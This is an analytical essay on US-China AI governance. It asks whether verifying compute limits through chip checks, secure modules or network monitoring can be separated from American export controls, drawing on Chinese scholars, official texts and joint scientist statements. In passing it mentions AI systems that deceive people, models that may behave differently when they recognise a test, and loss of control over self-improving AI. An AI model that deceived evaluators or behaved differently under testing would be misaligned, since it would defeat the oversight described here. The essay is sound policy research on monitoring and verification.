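*Paradigm Reconstruction of Global Computing Power Governance*, an article in a South China Normal University journal, treats compute as a new factor of production and identifies four problems: missing rules, incompatible technical systems, uneven development and doubtful sustainability. It attributes these to the economics of the technology, the pursuit of profit and geopolitics. The abstract proposes multilateral coordination, open standards for the underlying technology, cooperation on green computing, and help for countries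 with little capacity. Safety is one of the article's goals, but none of these proposals involves checking how anyone's chips are used.

Yang Miaoxin, Zhang Shenglan and Li Qing (2024) are blunter about who is at fault. *Impact and Governance Strategies of Artificial Intelligence on Global Industrial Chain Security* says the United States leads a "compute monopoly" and uses controls on chips and cloud services to hold other countries back. Some of their evidence is poor. They put China's shortfall at about 120 million servers a year, many times the number bought worldwide.

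For data that crosses borders, they want an international regulator to supervise the flows and punish violations, and an international court for the largest disputes. For algorithms, they want a UN committee to write global rules. For compute, they propose forums, cheap loans, donated equipment, training and jointly written norms. They are willing, at least in principle, to put a supervisor above states, but they don't think compute needs one because they see it as a scarce good that countries should share more fairly.

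Yao Xu and colleagues (2026) come closer to the English meaning in *全球人工智能治理趋势* (roughly, "Trends in Global AI Governance"), a Fudan University report from July. They write that when governance uses compute as its lever, countries with more compute are usually better placed to shape the rules and how they work in practice. This is an objection to the method as well as to Washington. As evidence that compute is concentrated, they note that North America, Europe and Asia had 484 of the 500 supercomputers in the November 2025 TOP500 ranking. The ranking is voluntary and omits many AI clusters, but compute is clearly concentrated.

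The argument is only partly right. A limit on large training runs would bind the countries with the most compute, currently the United States first and China second. A country without a large cluster would have nothing to declare, but it could still fairly complain that others had set the limit.

Yao and colleagues want a central role for the UN, common technical standards for things like model interfaces and evaluation tools, and computing centres that richer countries build jointly with poorer ones or open to them as aid. They don't discuss using compute for verification, although one problem they describe seems to call for it. They warn that a company could move a model's core training to a country with loose rules. To catch this, a regulator would need to know where large training runs take place. Yao and colleagues blame the problem on weak policy coordination and don't discuss it further.

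Zhao Minghao (2023), also of Fudan, shows that sharing information about chips can itself provoke objections. *地缘技术视角下的美国对华芯片遏压* (roughly, "US Chip Suppression of China from a Geo-technology Perspective") covers an early-warning system for chip shortages that Washington was promoting with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Members would share data on stocks, demand, deliveries, intermediate buyers and end users. Most of this would be ordinary commercial information, officially collected to spot shortages early, but Zhao concluded that it would give Washington what it needed to control the global chip supply chain. That worry would shrink considerably if China were a member with the same access.

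### How Chinese reviewers present the Western idea

Chinese specialists know that Western researchers discuss verification. In the first issue of an English-language journal from Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026), Lang Ping and Zhang Mengxi review 911 AI publications that seven Western think tanks released between January 2023 and April 2026. They class 247 as work on national strategy and great-power competition, and 94 as work on international cooperation and global governance.

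Lang and Zhang discuss compute and verification in different parts of the review. They mention oversight of "virtual computing" as one of CSIS's proposals for stronger export controls against China. Elsewhere they describe a proposal to rent chips to China instead of selling them, so that Washington could withdraw access at any time. They discuss verification under cooperation, citing a 2025 paper by Ben Bucknall and colleagues, which suggests that rivals could safely do joint research on verification mechanisms and shared protocols.

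Lang and Zhang's conclusion again separates chip controls from verification. They expect governments to place more refined security controls on high-end chips and cloud computing. They list "model verification" with catastrophic risk and nuclear stability as subjects on which China and the West might maintain a limited dialogue. They don't consider that the same record of chip use could serve both export-control officers and treaty inspectors.

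This may be partly due to the think tanks they chose, which were RAND, CSIS, CSET, Brookings, Carnegie, Stanford's AI institute and Bruegel in Brussels. They did not include IAPS and CNAS, which did much to develop location checks and on-chip controls. The review is therefore weak evidence that Chinese scholars have considered compute verification and rejected it. Many may have encountered compute oversight only as a proposal for enforcing export controls, as Yuyuan Tantian's readers did.

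Li Yan makes a similar division in the same issue. Li directs the technology and cyber security institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank with ties to the Ministry of State Security. If an AI system crossed a red line, such as a credible path to mass casualties, Li proposes suspending its development and bringing in third-party verification, but does not specify whether the verifiers would examine the model, the chips or both. On compute, Li asks for more investment in developing countries.

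### The Action Plan and the new organisation

China's official texts also call for expanding the supply of compute and addressing AI safety through testing. The government published its Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. The plan calls for faster construction of data centres and other computing infrastructure, common standards for compute, and support for developing countries that want to build their own AI. On safety, it favours risk testing, sharing information about threats, and platforms for countries to recognise each other's safety evaluations. It does not provide for inspecting data centres or reporting training runs.

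At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with headquarters in Shanghai. Officials said it would aim to promote cooperation on innovation, narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, and improve the coordination of governance. Yao and colleagues describe it as a platform for international cooperation aimed mainly at the Global South. It could one day take on inspections, but nobody has proposed that as a founding task.

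China's emphasis on access is popular abroad. According to Yao and colleagues, 143 countries sponsored or co-signed its UN resolution on building AI capacity, which the General Assembly adopted by consensus. Many of those governments are more worried about lacking compute than about others having too much.

Offering access to compute without conditions makes verification harder to arrange, because the supplier gives up one of the easiest ways to get inspectors admitted. Yao and colleagues recommend that Chinese projects never require a partner to cut ties with a rival camp, and that China not make technical help conditional on any particular system of regulation. This would appeal to countries that resent American conditions. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, states without nuclear weapons accept inspectors and keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology.

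Chinese authors usually say that AI governance should be based at the UN. The UN now has a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026, but neither carries out inspections. Yao and colleagues themselves think that limited resources, weak execution and disputes among the great powers make the UN better suited to coordinating others and building capacity. If Beijing wants a UN body to check compute, member states would first have to create one and give it powers that China, the United States and others have so far not offered.

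### What Beijing already knows about Chinese data centres

The Chinese government collects much of the information a compute inspector would ask for. A company that rents out servers in China needs a telecoms licence, and since 2012 the industry ministry has required applicants to build systems that record their facilities and show which customers use which internet addresses.

China's Energy Conservation Law also requires any organisation that uses at least 10,000 tonnes of coal equivalent a year to file an annual report on its consumption. A data centre would reach that threshold with a steady electrical load of about 9 megawatts, enough to run perhaps 6,000 H100s with their servers and cooling. Frontier training clusters are many times larger, so they would be far above the threshold.

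The national computing network may eventually give officials a more current view of computing capacity. It is meant to connect data centres so that a customer in Shanghai can use idle servers in a western province where power is cheaper. In May 2025 the industry ministry set out a plan to give computing resources standard identifiers. The ministry wants a network by 2028 that can find available public capacity in real time. That can work only if operators disclose what machines they have and how busy those machines are.

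From these records, an official could learn roughly where the large data centres are, who rents servers in them and how much power they draw. The records would not show how much computation went into a particular model, because none of these rules depends on the size of a training run. Officials would have to estimate that from the number of chips and the hours of use, or ask the developer.

These rules do not show that Beijing is ready for international verification. Every government supervises companies on its own territory, and China's rules exist to save energy, police the internet and fill idle servers. The network plan concerns public capacity, so it need not cover clusters that companies build for themselves or that the military runs. More importantly, an international agreement would subject the Chinese government itself to inspection, and its own records would not be enough to show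 that it was complying. The same would be true of American records.

If China agreed to declare its large data centres, it could probably draw up a first list quickly from records it already holds under its domestic system. The United States might need longer because it revoked its own reporting order.

### Tracing rare earths through foreign factories

China's export controls are a closer test, because they apply to foreigners. The Export Control Law of 2020 requires exporters of controlled goods to document who will use them and for what. The buyer must promise not to pass the goods on or change their use without permission, and Chinese authorities may check. In April 2025 Beijing extended this kind of licensing to seven rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for powerful magnets and many electronic parts.

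The Commerce Ministry's Announcement No. 61 of October 2025 went much further. It required foreign companies to obtain a Chinese licence for certain sales to other foreign countries, if Chinese rare earths made up even a tiny share of the product's value. Sellers also had to pass a compliance notice to the next buyer, so that the obligation would follow the material along the supply chain. The resemblance to the American rule of November 2026 on data centres is hard to miss:

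| | American rule on data centres | Chinese rule on rare earths |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign company that needs a licence | A supplier or operator serving Chinese customers above a set amount of compute | A seller of listed products in which Chinese rare earths make up at least 0.1% of the value |
| Question about ownership | Does the customer have its headquarters in China or another listed place, or owners there? | Is the buyer on a Chinese restricted list, or at least half owned by a company that is? |
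| Use of most concern | Training advanced AI models | Making advanced chips, or AI with military potential |
| Government that gets the information | The United States | China |

Beijing's phrase "long-arm jurisdiction" would describe either column. In November 2025, during a trade truce, Beijing suspended the announcement for a year, before most of it had taken effect. But officials had already published and defended it, so they evidently considered it legitimate for China, at least, to follow a product through other countries' factories.

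Retaliation partly explains the announcement, which came ten days after Washington extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it. A government can copy a practice it still thinks is wrong. But retaliation does not explain the ordinary duty to identify end users, which dates from the 2020 law and which Chinese officials treat as a normal part of controlling sensitive exports.

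China's rare-earth rules are a better precedent for declarations and customer checks than for hardware-enabled mechanisms. A magnet has no firmware and cannot send a signed reply to a server, so China traces rare earths through certificates, notices and occasional checks. The Cyberspace Administration's complaint about Nvidia concerned functions inside the chip that a buyer could not examine. A Chinese official could consistently accept paperwork on who uses a chip and still refuse to let the chip transmit information about its owner.

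They are also just as one-sided as the Chip Security Act. Beijing would receive the information and decide what to do with it, and it did not offer to let foreigners trace anything inside China.

### American inspectors in Chinese companies

China has accepted foreign oversight in at least one arrangement. Under a 2004 understanding between the US and Chinese commerce departments, American officials visit Chinese companies to check that controlled American goods are where the buyer said they would be. China's Commerce Ministry arranges the visits and sends its own officials along.

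The visits have often been delayed. In October 2022 BIS announced that if a foreign government held up a check for 60 days, BIS could add the company to a list of buyers that Washington had been unable to verify. After another 60 days, the company could face much heavier restrictions. Cooperation then improved, and in August 2023 BIS removed 27 Chinese organisations from the list after confirming who they were and what they did.

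This precedent is better evidence of Beijing's limits than its domestic records are. Chinese officials let foreign inspectors in to enforce a purely American rule, which suggests that Beijing does not reject outside inspection in principle. Chinese companies kept the access to American goods that they wanted, and the ministry kept control of the visits. The inspectors were also checking particular imports, not looking for undeclared data centres or for breaches by the Chinese state.

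Inspectors enforcing a limit on AI training would need the right to arrive at short notice. If the host government can delay a visit for two months, an operator has ample time to move chips or finish a training run. But under the 2004 arrangement, the Chinese ministry has largely kept control over the timing of visits.

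## What kinds of AI verification have Chinese experts and officials supported?

In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026), Dong Ting, an associate professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that rivals should build ways of verifying AI safety now, without waiting for political trust. Dong argues in the same article that American talk of AI safety gives export controls "a respectable name".

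Chinese experts who support verification mostly want to test AI models and record the models' behaviour. Some of the country's best-known scientists have gone further and signed joint statements with Western colleagues that support monitoring data centres and, eventually, building checks into chips. Chinese officials have agreed to discuss AI risks with Washington and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, but these commitments fall well short of verification.

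### Verification before trust

Dong objects to how the terms "safety case" and "frontier threshold" are used. A safety case is a developer's structured argument that a system is safe enough to release, and a frontier threshold is the level of ability at which stricter rules apply. Dong accepts that the dangers behind these terms are real, but thinks the terms are also used to protect American companies and control market access. The main example is Mythos, a powerful model that the American developer Anthropic at first offered only to selected institutions. According to Dong, access to such models depends more on geopolitical camps than on anyone's safety record.

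Dong offers no figures for that claim. It also fits chip controls poorly, because Washington has openly justified them on military grounds and had little need to cite safety. The complaint about testing is stronger, because Chinese scientists can't repeat the tests if American institutions write the standards and American companies keep their models closed. Dong also concedes that a Chinese safety pledge gives Washington little reassurance if no outsider can check it.

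The usual advice is to rebuild trust first and cooperate later. Dong thinks this is the wrong order, because Cold War arms control worked between governments that did not trust each other and relied on seismic monitoring, satellite images and on-site inspections. For AI, Dong proposes several kinds of evidence:

- Before release, third parties test whether a model can write attack code, spread dangerous knowledge or deceive people, using tests that others can repeat.
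- After release, the system keeps tamper-evident records of which model ran, which tools it used and what it did.
- Where a model has written code, mathematicians can sometimes prove that the code does what the developer claims.
- Cryptographic proofs let a developer show an outsider that something happened without revealing the model's weights or data.

Dong's proposals do not include chip tracking or any other check on compute. All the proposed methods examine models that inspectors already know about, so a developer could submit one model, pass every test, and train a more dangerous one in a data centre unknown to inspectors. During the Cold War, satellites and seismometers could detect activity that the other side had not declared, but Dong proposes no equivalent for AI.

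Tamper-evident records might also make verification depend on chips again. An operator who can change a server's software can also change its records, unless the hardware signs them, as in attestation. Dong doesn't discuss who would make or hold the signing key.

Dong acknowledges that governments would still argue about where to draw red lines and where the test data came from. Inspectors would have to assume that developers might cheat. Unlike arms inspectors, they would also have to deal with models that may behave differently when they recognise a test. Dong therefore wants verification to be "continuous, independent and jointly designed". The last condition excludes American checks that China had no part in designing, including those in the Chip Security Act, but not a chip check that both countries designed together.

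### A more cautious agenda for official talks

Dong's colleague Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), has a more modest programme. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) wants the two governments to concentrate on risks they share.

Xiao expects the quickest progress on misuse by terrorists, criminals and other non-state groups. For example, the governments could name types of critical infrastructure that deserve special protection and draw up voluntary lists of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. On failures of advanced AI systems, Xiao proposes a joint technical working group to compare testing methods, incident reports and release practices. Child protection and jobs would be the least sensitive topics. Xiao also suggests that agencies on each side name emergency contacts for serious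 AI incidents.

Most of this involves sharing information. Xiao does not propose any way for one government to check whether the other is telling the truth, and does not mention oversight of compute. The two Tsinghua scholars also disagree about trust. Xiao thinks progress in official talks probably depends on "a minimum level of mutual confidence", whereas Dong wants verification because that confidence is missing. They may disagree partly because Dong is mainly asking scientists to develop methods, which they can do even in a bad political climate, while Xiao is advising governments, which may refuse to meet at all.

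To protect the talks, Xiao asks both sides to avoid "additional rounds of sanctions or technology restrictions immediately preceding a dialogue". The US Commerce Department nevertheless released its rule on Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres on 16 November 2026, two days before an Asia-Pacific summit where Trump and Xi were due to discuss AI. Xiao's request is about timing, so a government could meet it without giving up export controls, though Washington would have had to delay the rule by a few days or weeks.

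Testing models instead of chips would not remove the suspicion. Xiao reports that China's national vulnerability database identified what it called a backdoor in Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and that Alibaba then stopped its staff from using it. American officials have considered extra security reviews of Chinese models. A Chinese tester of an American model would wonder what the supplier had not disclosed, much as a Chinese buyer of an H20 chip would.

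### What Chinese and Western scientists have signed together

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are meetings at which senior scientists from China and the West draft joint statements on extreme risks. Yoshua Bengio of Canada, Stuart Russell of the United States, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University started the series in October 2023. Yao and Bengio have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. There have been five meetings, according to Tsinghua's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

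| Meeting | What someone would check | Who would do the checking | Chinese signatories include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Large data centres; developers' security and model safety | Governments and independent auditors | Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Large models and training runs; each country's regulation | Domestic regulators, with an international audit | Yao, Zhang, Zeng, Xue Lan, Fu Ying |
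| Venice, September 2024 | Developers' test results and, later, other states' declarations | Auditors and states | Yao, Zeng, Xue, Fu, Tang Jie |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Whether AI systems cross agreed red lines | An international body would coordinate | Yao, Zhang, Xue, Fu, Wei Kai |
| London, April 2026 | Models' ability to help with cyber and biological attacks | Leading AI countries, each at home | Yao, Zhang |

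The first three statements all mention compute or the facilities that house it. The Oxford signatories wrote that governments "should monitor large-scale data centers", according to *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) from CHAI, a research centre in Berkeley. The official Chinese version contains the same sentence, so the idea did not come from a loose translation.

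In Beijing the signatories were more specific. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) called for immediate "domestic registration for AI models and training runs above certain compute or capability thresholds". Registration would show a government what developers were building inside its borders. Governments would also face oversight from other countries, because a country's access to global markets would depend on whether an international audit found its rules good enough. Two people from leading Chinese AI companies signed the statement: Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance.

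The clearest Chinese endorsement of hardware-based verification is in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), produced in Venice. The signatories set out a sequence in which researchers would first develop methods that let states check a developer's test results. Later methods might let one state check another's safety claims, including "declarations of significant training runs". Eventually, verification could combine independent audits, software records and "hardware-enabled mechanisms on AI chips".

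The signatories included Yao; Xue Lan, an AI governance expert at Tsinghua; Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; and Tang Jie, Zhipu AI's chief scientist. They gave hardware as an example of what "could" happen "eventually", without asking Beijing to install anything or specifying what the mechanisms would measure. But they also asked for international teams to develop and stress-test the methods, which would partly address the Chinese objection to tools that Americans design and control.

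The same signatories asked developers to provide a "high-confidence safety case" before releasing the most capable models. Dong now says that the term "safety case," among others, serves American industrial policy, but senior Chinese scientists evidently did not consider it suspect in 2024. Dong is criticizing how Americans use the term.

The later meetings focused much less on compute. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* summarises the Shanghai statement as a call for "Global Verifiable Red Lines", meaning actions that AI must never take, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. The signatories included Wei Kai, who directs the AI institute at a research academy under China's industry ministry. The meeting ended on 25 July 2025, six days before the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia.

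The London statement, which Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research published in both languages, deals with cyberattacks and biological weapons. Its signatories want leading AI countries to develop their own capacity to test models. They also want governments and developers to agree on capability levels that trigger testing and delay a release. They would put these duties into "a legal compact" instead of relying on voluntary promises. They do not propose checks on compute or a way for one state to verify another's conduct.

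One explanation is that the dispute over the H20 made chip checks awkward for the Chinese participants. A simpler one is that each meeting had its own theme. The Shanghai meeting was about AI systems that deceive people, and the London meeting was about attacks by groups that might only need to download a model. Counting large training runs would do little to stop these groups.

### Hardware checks after the H20 dispute

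*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a July 2026 report, lists five research directions that matter across every area of risk. One is "hardware-enabled mechanisms" with which companies or even states could "prove they are honoring commitments without exposing proprietary information". Casper and Mindermann were two of the lead writers for the report, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries.

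Yao, Xue, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Lab sat on the report's steering committee. Contributors came from Huawei, Alibaba, ByteDance and the same industry-ministry academy as Wei. The report cites *Secure, Governable Chips*, the CNAS paper that Yuyuan Tantian drew on in its attack on the H20. A year after that campaign, prominent Chinese scientists still put their names to a report that treats such mechanisms as worth studying.

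Their support has limits. All the contributors took part in a personal capacity, so Huawei has not endorsed hardware checks. The report is about research, not policy, and Casper and Mindermann note that contributors disagree about how to rank the priorities. Supporting research into a device does not commit anyone to building one or allowing it into a Chinese data centre. Still, the Singapore wording differs considerably from the Chip Security Act, because the party under inspection would use the hardware to prove its own compliance while its secrets stayed protected.

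The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and CISS have run US-China Track II talks on AI and international security since October 2019. In Track II talks, scholars and former officials take part without authority to commit their governments. In an August 2026 notice, CISS counted 14 rounds and urged China and the United States to work together on developing and governing AI. The notice does not mention verification, but it is only a few lines long, so the subject may still have come up in the talks.

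The private talks have been more regular than the official ones. Xiao notes that the two governments held an AI dialogue in May 2024 and then had no official talks on AI for more than two years. Xiao thinks experts in IDAIS and the Track II talks have already discussed many of the technical questions, so the main obstacles are political.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi agreed to open an official AI dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026. In September, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington, Chinese and American teams discussed AI during their trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Putting AI safety on the trade negotiators' agenda makes it harder to separate from tariffs and chip sales.

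After the summit, both governments published short passages on AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. Each government said the purpose of the dialogue was to "exchange views on risks and benefits", and that the two countries would set up a communication channel for incidents. Neither passage mentions verification, compute, chips or data centres.

The governments even use different names for the technology. The White House calls it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that both leaders had agreed to use that term, but the Chinese text still refers to "AI". Stan also notes that the White House did not define what counts as an incident. A channel like this depends on each government choosing to report its own problems, whereas verification is meant to uncover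 what a government would rather not report.

Washington has shown no more public interest than Beijing in going further. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control". So the current American government would probably reject the kind of international body that Yao and others asked for in Shanghai, even if Beijing proposed one.

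On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi would advance the new dialogue when they met in Shenzhen during the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the two sides also expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping humans in command, and that Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

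Comparing test methods is very close to what Xiao proposed. Dong's first method is a much more demanding version, because officials can explain how they test models without letting anyone from the other country run a test or see the results. The day before the summit, public statements still had not explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

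American specialists had not expected much more. At a Brookings event in October, reported in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested that the two countries start by selectively sharing information about incidents, some of it already public. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thought technical exchanges could make AI safer without binding limits on either side. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, rejected arms control as a framework for now, and if he is right, the governments do not yet have an agreement to verify. His reasons were that the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data needed for such negotiations.

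### How much do the scholars reveal about government policy?

Several of these scholars have access to people in power. Yao, Xue and Zeng help lead the China AI Safety and Development Association, founded in February 2025 as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. IDAIS participants presented both the Beijing and the Shanghai statements to senior Chinese officials. The organisers recall that officials "expressed enthusiasm" for the Beijing statement, which included compute thresholds and an international audit. This is weak evidence of support, because it is easy to express enthusiasm at a meeting with famous scientists, and the organisers do not explain which proposals the officials liked.

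Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned three months later that people could lose control of AI that improves itself, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). In September 2026, China's main cybersecurity standards body gave a similar warning. This sequence suggests that scientists' concerns about risk can enter official documents, though the standards body may have reached its view independently.

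Chinese officials have expressed concern about AI risk but have not yet supported verification. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants governments to coordinate on AI, collected encouraging Chinese remarks in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). In July 2026, for example, Xi called for "technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems" to keep AI under human control. No official quoted in the collection offers foreign inspectors access to a Chinese model, laboratory or data centre. MIRI would very likely have included such an offer, because it was looking for good news.

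In 2023 China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that humanity must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Two years later, in the dispute over kill switches, the Cyberspace Administration demanded explanations from Nvidia about remote shutdown. The two positions are compatible if Beijing cares about who controls the button, but Zhang did not say who should control it or how anyone would confirm that it worked.

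The scholars may also be trying to persuade their government rather than speaking for it. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) presents the association as the experts' own creation. Dong and Xiao wrote for English-speaking readers, and Xiao complains that Beijing "has yet to articulate publicly a clear agenda" for the talks, which a scholar relaying the government's position would not need to do.

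Chinese experts' views are better evidence of what they can safely propose than of what Beijing has decided. They suggest that a good deal is open for discussion, including third-party tests, international audits and even checks in chips. The government has taken up only the less demanding ideas. Exchanges on testing and a channel for incidents became part of official diplomacy within months of the May agreement. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, scientists proposed registering large training runs, but neither government included the idea in its account of the September summit more than two years later.

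## Can compute verification be separated from technology denial?

Engineers can probably separate compute verification from technology denial, but not with the tools that are ready now. Nvidia's location checks run on American chips and depend on signatures that an American company vouches for. Designs that avoid this are still proposals or in early testing. Even with a finished neutral design, Washington would need to promise not to use what it learns from inspections to tighten its export controls, which it has not offered to do.

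### The case against separation

Suppose a Chinese official accepts that both countries should limit dangerous AI. The official could still give four reasons for refusing to verify the limit through compute:

1. The tools work only on American chips.
2. The company that makes the chips, or its government, holds the keys.
3. The data would show Washington what to restrict next.
4. China would get no technology in return for complying.

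Any one of these could be enough for Beijing to refuse, so a defender of compute verification needs an answer to each.

The dependence on American chips is a technical problem that engineers can avoid. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, June 2026) proposes monitoring the cables that connect AI servers to the outside world, which would work with any maker's chips. The official would still be right about the experiments so far, because researchers have mostly run them on Nvidia hardware.

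The problem of keys is partly technical and partly a political question of which people or institutions should hold one. In Nvidia's system, a chip's signature counts because Nvidia vouches for it. Designers could instead require approval from several governments, or let each government check the evidence on its own computers. Sharing a trusted device would be harder. According to Cankaya, researchers on nuclear treaties spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

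In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) explains what inspection data might reveal about a country. To check the size of a training run, an inspector might ask how many chips a site has, how they connect and how busy they are. The answers could also show how fast the country can mobilise computing power and where its bottlenecks lie. Records of outages could reveal how reliable its chips are, and an intelligence agency could store all this data and learn more from it later with better AI.

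Daley proposes "filterability", which means inspectors get only the answer they need and the inspected country can check what they took. Cryptography may help because, as Lawfare describes, one party can run an agreed program on its private data and prove the result to another party without showing the data. But Daley thinks nobody yet knows whether filtering would work across a whole monitoring system against a hostile state. Technology can also only reduce what a government learns, and politicians would still decide how to use the information it does get.

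The lack of any reward is entirely political. American proposals to relax export controls in return for hardware checks have left China out. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest a wider bargain that would replace bans on whole countries with checks on how buyers use exported chips. Chip companies would earn more, and Washington could still prevent the uses it fears. Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification*, also say that such checks could make broad chip exports feasible. These are researchers' ideas, not offers from the US government.

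Beijing could gain from a cap on compute even if it never received another American chip, because the cap would constrain the larger American clusters more. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* summarises a simple game-theoretic model in which such an agreement holds if cheating would give a country at most a 75% chance of winning the race, racing carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and winning is not hugely more attractive than keeping the existing balance of power. None of these conditions concerns chip imports. The difficulty is then persuading Washington to join, since, as Daley points out, a country that expects a lasting lead has little reason to do so.

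### One agreement, three ways to check it

Suppose both countries agree that nobody will train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. If an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, 10,000 of them would reach the cap in:

10²⁶ ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 290 days

A cluster of 100,000 would need 29 days. So inspectors could leave small sites alone, but they would have to know what large clusters were being used for from week to week.

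### Pings from Nvidia chips

The simplest check would use Nvidia's existing tools. Servers approved by the US government would measure how long each registered chip takes to send a signed reply, and count the chips near each declared site. Inspectors would then use that number and the chip's speed to calculate the largest run the site could have completed. A site with 5,000 H100s would need more than a year and a half to reach the cap, so inspectors could clear it without further questions.

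Timing a chip's replies provides almost no evidence of whether a cluster of 100,000 chips is complying, because it doesn't show what the chips are doing or whether two sites are working on the same model. Nvidia could also apply the check to American data centres, but Beijing would then have to trust an American company's reports about American chips.

### A jointly designed secure module

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a module, called a flexHEG, that would seal each AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure. A second chip inside, the guarantee processor, would handle everything that enters or leaves. Checking the cap would take four steps:

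1. The guarantee processor records how much work its AI chip does, and signs the record.
2. Guarantee processors across the cluster exchange their records and add up the total for each model.
3. The cluster issues a signed statement that the model took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, without giving the exact number or the training method.
4. If someone tries to open an enclosure, the module erases its signing key and can issue no more statements.

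Anyone from the chip's owner to a group of governments could control the module's rules. If governments chose verification only, the module would issue statements and never stop a chip. They could also have it block any run above the cap, making it a tool for disabling chips, though under shared control. Even routine updates raise this worry, because the designers suggest that a module could block a chip whose owner had not installed an update for, say, three months. Beijing would want to know what would happen to its chips if Washington refused to approve the next update. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes a baseline set of rules as a fallback.

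The flexHEG designers anticipated fears of a hidden switch. An enclosure could destroy the chip in response to tampering, but they would keep the self-destruct circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely. David Dalrymple (davidad), who originated the concept, says that a flexHEG must by definition be trustworthy to the chip's owner. He contrasts it with Intel's Management Engine, one of the examples that Chinese commentators used against the H20.

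Aarne and Petrie consider three ways to earn that trust. International experts could vet an existing security chip, which would be quick, but companies rarely build such chips to withstand a hostile state. Engineers from both sides could design a new module together and justify every choice to each other, which would make it harder to hide a weakness. Or each side could supply its own guarantee processor, and the module would release a result only if the two processors agreed. Aarne and Petrie think this duplication might raise the added cost from, say, 5% to 10%.

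Duplication protects against forged results better than it protects against a shutdown. In their example, the device locks whenever the American and Chinese processors disagree, so a hidden timer in either country's processor could halt the other country's data centres. Each side might hesitate to use that power because the other had it too, but both would have a possible kill switch in their data centres.

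The module is also years away. davidad divides the engineering into six problems and says that not all of them are completely solved. Ansari considers on-chip counting of operations technically plausible but says it has no working prototype, and cites an estimate of up to four years to develop such mechanisms and another four for them to spread widely enough.

Even this neutral design may need export controls to get started. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* says the two main forces likely to drive development are US export controls and companies' wish to protect their models from theft. It recommends that export rules require some of the same security features. Early versions might therefore reach foreign data centres as an American condition of sale, and governments would adapt them for a treaty later. Chinese officials would have good reason to remember that the technology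 was introduced through US export controls.

### Network taps and recomputation

Cankaya's approach starts from the fact that secret AI work is of little use unless its results can leave the data centre. Inspectors record all the traffic and later check that the work the operator declared explains it:

1. A device on the cables copies the traffic and computes a hash of each piece, a short fingerprint that does not reveal the contents.
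2. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the operator keeps the full data.
3. The operator lists what each stretch of traffic was, for example part of a training run or a reply to a customer.
4. The verifier picks some of the hashes at random, and the operator feeds the matching data into an isolated group of computers inside the data centre.
5. Each side's own computers repeat the calculation. If the results match the records and each other, the verifier learns only that the sample passed.

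If an operator changed the data later, it would no longer match the hash, so a cover story invented afterwards would fail. Checking a random sample takes less work than checking every record. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate that 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of catching an operator who misreported one record in a thousand.

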